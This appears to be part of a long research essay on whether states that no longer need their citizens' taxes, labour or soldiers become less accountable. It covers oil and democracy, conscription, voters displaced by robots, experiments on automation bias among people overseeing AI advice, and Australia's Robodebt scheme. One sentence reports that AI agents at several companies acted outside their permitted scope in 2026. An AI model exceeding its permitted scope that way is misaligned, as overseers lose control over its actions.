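Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and rated how democratic each country was from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. Each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower five years later. A country with fuel exports worth 40 per cent of GDP would score about 1.4 points lower than a similar country with no fuel exports.

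But Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a few control variables can't account for all the differences. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything about it that never changes. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. He reported this in a footnote, adding that most of his other variables lost significance too. His data covered only 27 years, which may have been too short for such a test.

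Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected data going back to 1800. They plotted resource income against democracy in 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy tended to fall in only eight of them as resource income rose. It tended to rise in 19, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. Their statistical models, which covered up to 163 countries, also gave no sign that oil hinders democracy.

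Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person in a year before 1918, and only four did so in 1949. Even then, foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments seized their assets or forced better terms on them, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments took 50 per cent of oil profits in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974.

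They also object that Haber and Menaldo mostly compared oil states with their own past, which can't show whether those states would have become democratic faster without oil. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil did so faster over the same years, so oil may still have slowed the change in oil states.

The table gives the yearly chance that a country made a transition to democracy, according to Andersen and Ross.

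| Period | Value of oil that separates the groups, per person | Countries below it | Countries above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | $100 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | $100 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980 | $500 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | $500 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Small differences in the yearly chance of becoming democratic add up over time. If its yearly chance stayed the same from 1981 to 2002, a country with less than $100 of oil per person would have a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic during those 22 years. A country with more than $100 would have a 29 per cent chance, and one with more than $500 would have a 15 per cent chance.

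The later effect of oil also appears when Andersen and Ross compare countries with themselves over time, but its size depends heavily on the date they choose for the change. A rise of about $2,600 in yearly oil income per person lowers democracy by one point out of 100 over five years if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. Oil income seems to help dictators survive, but many other factors matter more.

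Oil had no clear effect on democracy while private companies kept most of the profit, but it became harmful once governments collected the money. Andersen and Ross attribute the harm to this change, though they cannot prove it because they lack reliable data on when each country took control of its oil. If they are right, the history of oil supports the warning from Kulveit and colleagues that paying citizens out of taxes on AI companies could make the state less dependent on its citizens.

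### Newer evidence on oil

Researchers have published hundreds of studies of this subject since 2001 (Ross 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*), and they still disagree. Ahmadov's meta-analysis, *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), found that more oil goes with less democracy across the world, but that the relationship varies considerably between regions and between countries with different institutions. Masi and Ricciuti also find that oil's effect on democracy differs between countries. By contrast, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect on any of three common measures of democracy and civil rights. Some researchers think the apparent worldwide pattern is the result of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

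*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. It used ratings from V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of experts to judge how democratic each country is. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic than before.

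That count exaggerates the effect because many countries without oil also became more democratic in the same decades. Measured against the general trend among oil producers, democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points after 15 years. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about 20 points in the larger producers among them, though there were only six of these.

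The changes in between broadly fit the theory. Government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of GDP over the ten years after the peak. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive, but state violence declined only after about a decade. Even so, the former oil states remained much less democratic than countries that had never had oil.

This is probably the best evidence from oil that a government's need for its people affects how it treats them, because it follows the same countries over time as their governments come to need their people again. It also suggests that people can recover lost influence, but they recovered it because the oil was running out, and AI systems will not run out in the same way.

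*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) separates the effect of oil money from the decisions of the politicians who receive it. Brazil divides royalties from offshore oil among coastal municipalities by a fixed formula based on the oil price and each municipality's population and position relative to the wells. No mayor controls any of these, and the wells are too far out to sea to affect the local economy directly. Royalties to the median municipality roughly tripled when Brazil discovered large new fields and world prices rose.

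Bhavnani and colleagues compared about 950 municipalities. More oil money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. Politicians there used the windfall to hire more public employees and spend more on administration, and they also spent more on their campaigns. The researchers argue that where councils, courts and auditors work well, politicians expect such abuses to be discovered and are less tempted. This supports the adaptation reply, but all the municipalities belonged to a national democracy whose courts and elections did not depend on local oil.

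### Norway and the order of events

Norway is the usual example of a country that oil did not harm. When it found its first large field in 1969, its parliamentary government was 85 years old and women's suffrage was 56. By the 1990s, fuel exports made up about 13 per cent of its GDP, slightly more than Iran's share in 1983 in Ross's figures, and it remained one of the most democratic countries in the world.

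The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whose 1997 account Bhavnani and colleagues summarise, credits the institutions Norway already had. Its civil service and parliament could work out alternative policies, correct mistakes and limit the scramble for oil money. The country was also rich enough that it did not urgently need a new source of revenue. Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, may be a newer case of the same kind. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics, though a few years is a short time to judge by.

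Norway's oil wealth gave its government the chance to stop needing taxpayers, but it chose to keep relying on them. Since 1996 the government has paid its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and it aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which it now puts at 3 per cent a year. The fund pays for between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes pay for most of the rest.

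Norway's oil fund is good evidence for the adaptation reply, because parliament foresaw a danger and acted before the harm arrived. It is much weaker evidence about how a government behaves once it does not need its people's money, because Norway's government never reached that point. A country could set up a similar fund for taxes on AI. But Norway could still tax wages, and if AI replaced most workers, a government would have little revenue other than the AI taxes.

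### From oil states to near-complete independence

The small Gulf monarchies come closest to needing neither their citizens' taxes nor their labour. About one in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens receive well-paid public jobs, free health care and other benefits but have little say in government, a position that resembles relative disempowerment. The economy needs foreign workers far more than it needs citizens, yet these workers have fewer rights and can be sent home.

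A government can therefore be generous to people whose work it doesn't need while mistreating those whose work it needs. But the rulers still rely on their citizens as officials, officers and loyal supporters, and a large oil income makes it cheap to keep a small population happy.

Kuwait's history suggests how much this remaining dependence can matter. Its rulers suspended the elected parliament in 1976 and again in 1986. In October 1990, during the Iraqi occupation, the exiled ruling family needed its people's support and promised to restore the constitution. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992. The emir suspended parliament again in 2024.

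These results do not extend straightforwardly to a state run by AI. The country most reliant on fuel exports in Ross's list was Brunei, where they equalled 48 per cent of GDP. If his estimate held up to 95 per cent, a country at that level would score 3.3 points lower than one with no fuel exports. A democracy with a score of 9 would fall to 5.7, a serious decline but well short of dictatorship. That calculation assumes that each step towards a government's independence from its people has the same effect. Andersen and Ross think oil-rich autocracies may instead have passed a threshold in the 1970s, after which they could withstand pressures that brought down other dictatorships. Data from oil states cannot show whether there is another threshold at the point where a ruler no longer needs soldiers or officials.

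Most of the findings also concern dictatorships that failed to become democratic. Several studies that Andersen and Ross cite found no average effect of oil on countries that were already democracies. That is reassuring for today's democracies, but the democracies in those studies all still needed most of their people to work.

### Armies that need fewer soldiers

States have also needed their people to fight. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and supply large numbers of men. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful, and governments shrank them.

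Scheve and Stasavage have argued elsewhere that mass armies helped ordinary people win higher taxes on the rich. Governments that forced poorer men to risk their lives found it hard to reject demands that the wealthy sacrifice too. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918, and countries that mobilised fewer men in the First World War generally raised their taxes less. This demand lost force as armies shrank, and the American top rate fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. But taxes also fell for many other reasons, including worries about slow growth and competition between countries for investment.

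Voting rights did not shrink in the same way. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was sending men to Vietnam who were too young to vote. It stopped drafting men two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, six years after it discharged its last conscripts.

Governments also did not generally cut social spending when they stopped conscripting people, and rights and pensions did not collapse. France, Spain, Italy and Germany all ended or suspended conscription between 2001 and 2011. Public social spending in OECD countries averaged about 15 per cent of GDP in 1980 and about 20 per cent in 2019. Ageing populations account for much of the increase, so some governments may still have become less generous than they would otherwise have been.

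People may have lost a kind of influence that figures on voting rights and social spending do not measure. In a 2011 survey experiment, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans were less willing to support a war if it required a draft. A government that replaces the draft with a volunteer army therefore faces less opposition when it goes to war, even though its citizens have the same votes as before.

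States that ended conscription still depend heavily on human soldiers. The United States had about 3.5 million people in its armed forces in 1968 and has about 1.3 million today. The state has to persuade them to enlist, and they can still refuse an order. The need for soldiers can also return. Sweden decided in 2017 to bring back conscription, and Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024. A government that trusted machines to fight its next war would not have to plan for needing soldiers again, and the history of conscription does not show what would happen then.

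### Voters who lose work to robots

People whom employers no longer need can still vote. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen examined whether industrial robots affected the 2016 US presidential election. They estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots using its mix of industries and how quickly those industries were installing robots. A town that made cars, for example, was much more exposed than one that made clothes.

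Support for Donald Trump was higher in places more exposed to robots, even after the researchers allowed for foreign competition and for companies moving jobs abroad. They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election. Robots were less influential than this suggests. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so anything that swayed a small share of voters could have decided the result.

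In *We Were the Robots* (2019), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found a similar pattern in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Regions and individuals more exposed to robots gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties. To reduce the risk that local conditions explained both the robots and the votes, the researchers predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries. More exposed people also felt less able to influence politics, although their votes counted as much as anyone else's.

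New technology does not always have this effect. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll found that workers in Britain with middling or high education gained from the spread of computers between 1997 and 2017, and became more likely to vote and to support the party in power. A backlash against AI therefore depends on how many people lose from it, and perhaps on whether those people were used to doing well.

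These votes count as correction only if they lead a government to stop the harm and repair it. They clearly made politicians notice the anger in industrial regions, but it is less clear that anyone identified the cause. In *Misattributed Blame?*, the political scientist Nicole Wu found that American workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to oppose trade agreements and immigration. Such workers may also have had good reasons to worry about trade, but restricting it does not protect jobs from automation.

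The policies that followed in the United States did little to repair the harm. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the industries they protected, and that retaliation by other countries reduced farm employment. The governing party still gained support in places the tariffs were meant to help. A 2017 tax law also made robots cheaper to buy by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

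The 2016 vote changed the government without correcting the harm that robots had caused, but it did not necessarily damage institutions. People vote for nationalist parties for many reasons, and those parties can govern within the law. A backlash does lasting damage if the government it elects makes later corrections harder, such as by weakening the courts or changing the electoral rules to protect itself. The robot studies measure how people voted, not what the winners then did to institutions.

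The reaction was large compared with the number of jobs involved. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that robots had eliminated about 400,000 American jobs by 2007, in a labour force of roughly 150 million. This supports Jedlička's expectation that people will not accept displacement quietly. AI that displaced a hundred times as many people would presumably provoke a much greater reaction, but those people would have less money for campaigns and could no longer threaten to strike.

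### How often countries reverse democratic decline

If a society does choose a government that weakens democracy, it may still recover. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and four colleagues use V-Dem's data to identify 102 "U-turns" since 1900, in which a country becomes substantially less democratic and then soon becomes more democratic again. About 52 per cent of all periods of decline turned into U-turns, as did 73 per cent of those in the last 30 years. In nine out of ten U-turns, the country ended up at least as democratic as before.

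Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that slightly under half of all declines since 1900 ended in a fairly prompt and full recovery. The share is about two thirds for recent declines, if the nine-in-ten figure also holds for them. The fact that a country's democracy has begun to weaken is therefore not enough on its own to assume that the loss will be permanent.

Recovery often came only after democracy had broken down. Vanessa Boese and colleagues, in *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), found that only about one in five democracies avoided a breakdown once a serious decline had started. The two findings are compatible, because a country can lose its democracy and regain it a few years later. Avoiding a breakdown matters enormously to the people who would otherwise live through it or die in it, but the erosion hypothesis concerns permanent loss, so the rate of eventual recovery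 is the more relevant figure.

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* found that at the end of 2024, 45 countries were becoming less democratic and only 19 were becoming more democratic. Autocracies outnumbered democracies by 91 to 88, their first majority in more than twenty years. Almost all of the 45 governments still relied on human workers and soldiers, and most relied on ordinary taxpayers, so needing people does not guarantee that a government will respect their rights. A further decline in democracy over the next ten years would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI had caused it.

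The U-turns happened when rulers needed people's cooperation, and this often helped to reverse the decline. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens blocked their way, and enough members got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the quick vote was possible because citizens had resisted and because soldiers and police officers had carried out their orders passively. Automated forces would not have hesitated unless somebody had designed them to refuse such an order.

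## Experiments: whether people who oversee automated advice still decide

People who oversee AI systems need the independence that the South Korean soldiers showed and the skill to recognise when a system is wrong. The control reply assumes that overseers have both, but without them an overseer has only nominal control. Researchers have tested how well people oversee automated advice, first with alarms and risk scores and more recently with large language models.

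### How overseers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they act on bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name.

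Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it matches what one already believes. An official who accepts low scores for members of an ethnic minority but questions them for everyone else still uses her own judgement, yet she leaves the system's unfair results in place.

Overseers can also reject good advice, so a high rate of overruling doesn't prove that oversight is good. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions on 100 claims and gets 10 of them wrong. An official who approves every decision leaves those 10 errors. An official who overrules 30 decisions at random will on average correct 3 mistakes and reverse 27 correct decisions, leaving 34 errors. An official who overrules only 13 decisions, 8 of which were mistakes, leaves 7 errors.

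### Public officials and judges

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to consider a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs in which a prediction of poor performance conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Neither the 605 citizens in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second followed the algorithm significantly more than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

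The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, institutions can learn from a failure, though the experiment doesn't show how long the alertness lasts.

The experiments that found no automation bias tested only whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert, so a participant who followed bad predictions from both would not have counted as biased towards machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. People may therefore be no more likely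 to follow bad advice from a machine than from a person. But a single AI system can give the same bad advice in every office in a country, whereas human advisers tend to make different mistakes from one another.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is much more pessimistic about officials. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised the discretion of the human decision-maker, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". He compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

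Green argues that such policies can do harm because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the employee who has the final say, and then blame that employee when something goes wrong. His evidence predates today's language models, but this argument does not depend on which technology the agency uses.

Unlike the London police, judges often overrule algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges who saw recommendations from a pretrial risk score followed them 70 per cent of the time. The score may have influenced them less than that figure implies, since they might have made many of the same decisions without it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether judges are right to overrule such algorithms, using data on 62 American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. About nine in ten made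 worse decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. The rest did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. The sample is small, and it is hard to know what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but the finding suggests that good oversight is possible but uncommon.

A more encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault once caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could also consult the details of the call and the family's records, an advantage many overseers lack.

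### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure errors more precisely, because researchers often know the right answer. In a 2023 study that Sánchez describes, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

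| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. They compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so they also include the help that the right ones gave. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

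A smaller study, which did include readings without AI, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service as they examined 60 cases. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with its prompts. Missing these cancers when using the AI was an error of omission, which is especially hard to prevent because the reader has no alert to question.

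Language models can mislead doctors too, including doctors trained to use them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI to receive either a model's ordinary suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those with the ordinary suggestions scored 84.9 per cent, and those with the planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the effect of wrong advice compared with ordinary advice, not the effect of "AI exposure", to which the newsletter attributes the drop. The trial also could not test whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

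Managers may be no better protected. In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders report asking more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than those who talked to colleagues. One share price over one month is weak evidence, but the comparison is useful because talking to colleagues is the alternative many managers would have.

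Results from real clinics are less alarming. A 2026 randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with those of doctors whose patients had not. A statistical classifier could tell the two sets apart barely better than chance, so the doctors had probably not copied the chatbot's assessments. This is evidence against wholesale deference, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake, because their notes might also have looked the same if the chatbot had mostly agreed with them.

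The kind of participant also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the reported automation bias may therefore come from people who had little reason to check the advice.

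### Whether doctors lose skill

An overseer who can no longer do the work can't judge it or take it over again. The best-known evidence that overseers lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

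A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients, if AI caused it. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed or something else may have changed at the centres. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

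| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors work without AI again. This would reconcile the Norwegian and Polish results, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI.

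The Norwegian trial is a fairly weak test, however. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. There were also only six of them, so the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement over two years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

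If unaided skill does recover quickly, an organisation could withdraw a harmful system without much retraining. But even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Neither study included doctors who had learned the job with AI from the start, who would have to take over after decades of erosion.

### When people and AI do better together

The strongest medical trials found benefits from AI support. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard practice. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers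 would never have caused harm. In colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in a trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in a trial of 1,058.

AI support in the MASAI trial also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. This helps a health service short of radiologists, but it is also an example of the reduced dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A hospital could use the time saved to maintain its radiologists' skills, or it could train fewer radiologists.

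AI assistance can help courts too. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can grant the creditor a default judgment, and overworked staff review millions of these cases a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 188 judgments from Los Angeles and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, while another 10 per cent awarded too much money. The researchers then built an assistant that checks a case against legal requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. It reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62 per cent and their time by up to 34 per cent on the requirements that involved the most searching through documents. The audit gives some support to Perlman's complaint that critics compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work, because the court approved judgments it should have refused even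 though a human had the final say.

All these trials compare people with AI to people without it. The control reply also depends on people improving on what the AI would do alone, or at least not making it much worse, because otherwise employers and patients have a reason to remove them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians evidently did not use much of its good advice, though the trial did not establish why.

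The same pattern appears across many tasks. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that holds as AI improves, human review will add accuracy in fewer and fewer tasks. People may still want a veto for other reasons, but they will have to accept that it causes some mistakes.

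### Designs that keep people's judgement active

Overseers do better when checking is easy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explaining an AI's answer can make people rely on it too much, but reduces over-reliance when checking the answer takes much less effort than solving the problem. Sánchez offers a similar hypothesis to explain the medical results, which is that a doctor can check a marked spot in the bowel by looking at it, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. The hypothesis also fits the court assistant, whose users could compare each quotation with the original document.

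Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods on 199 people in 2021, and found that the methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An employer who chose software by asking staff what they liked would therefore tend to choose a less effective design.

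In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image belonged to a tumour, first without AI advice and then with it. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with advice, about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25 per cent. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the experts gave way more than 7 per cent of the time when wrong advice contradicted them. For the same reason, the 7 per cent is not directly comparable with the results of the mammogram study. Time pressure did not make the experts give way more often, but when they gave way under it, their estimates were further off.

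People also relied less on automated advice when they expected to answer for their decisions, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Employers and regulators can change all three, which supports the objection that institutions will adapt. But such measures take up working time, and competition gives organisations a reason to cut that time once a system seems reliable.

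Green would rely less on the individual overseer. He proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the tool. People would therefore make the main decision while they could still refuse the system, rather than relying on an employee to catch its errors case by case.

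### From individuals to institutions

These experiments measure individuals over minutes or months. Institutions also have audits, appeals and rivals, which can catch mistakes that no single overseer would notice. Doctors who used the Epic sepsis tool saw one patient at a time and could hardly have known how often it failed, but outside researchers found out by checking 38,455 hospital stays. An institution can therefore eventually correct itself even if the individuals in it have automation bias.

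The further layers add more if they are independent of the system they check. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people and the official who reviews its decisions catches 20 of the mistakes. Half of the remaining 80 people appeal, and a tribunal corrects 60 per cent of their cases, which helps another 24 people and leaves 56 without their money. If the tribunal relies on case summaries from the same AI system and corrects only 20 per cent, it helps 8 people and leaves 72 without their money. The experiments suggest how often an official might fail, but hardly any test an official and a tribunal together.

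Most of the experiments also use questions with a right answer, such as whether a patient has cancer. But much of the influence described by the erosion hypothesis is over questions with no right answer, such as how generous benefits should be. An overseer can't learn from a later test result that she has been deferring too much on those questions.

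## Case reports: how long it took to stop automated systems that went wrong

A real failure involves officials, tribunals and parliaments, but experiments rarely test them together. Two welfare scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, left unusually full records because official inquiries could demand documents and question ministers. In 2026, AI agents at several companies acted outside their permitted scope. That case is still unfolding, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

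### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. It did not use AI. A computer compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare office with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the computer spread the yearly income evenly across the year. But entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, so this averaging created false debts for people with irregular work.

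Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaged over the whole year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The student honestly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system counts A$1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income and the department demands money back.

The government had good reason to expect this before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* adds that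 there is no evidence this advice reached Human Services at the time.

Social Services warned Human Services in January 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. Human Services officials responded by deleting the references to averaging from their brief. The proposal sent to ministers in March said that the department would not change how it calculated overpayments. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later concluded that one senior official had deliberately misled the cabinet. Some of the officials responsible knew that the method was legally doubtful and chose to use it anyway, so this was not a case of automation bias.

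By the end of 2016, the department was sending out about 20,000 letters a week, and public criticism was intense. The Royal Commission thought that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Instead, ministers used the media to attack people who complained. The department hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help but never took delivery of its critical report. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

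The usual checks did little to stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department could have brought the question before a court by appealing, but it did not, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. As a result, each ruling helped only the claimant who had won it. In 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department cancelled it before the court could rule on the method.

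Another claimant, Deanna Amato, did get a ruling in November 2019, when the government conceded her case and the court declared that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. The government stopped raising debts on that basis the same month, five years after its lawyers' first warning and almost three years after the criticism became intense.

The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government had by then claimed A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, and they repaid almost A$752 million. In 2020, the government cancelled the debts and settled a class action, and the prime minister apologised. Refunds and cancelled debts made up most of the settlement's often-quoted value of A$1.8 billion. Compensation came to about A$112 million including legal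 costs, or less than A$300 for each person the government had pursued. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Money could not repair all of the harm. The Daily Aus reported in *‘Crude and cruel’* that the Royal Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and that its head, Catherine Holmes, was confident there had been other such tragedies.

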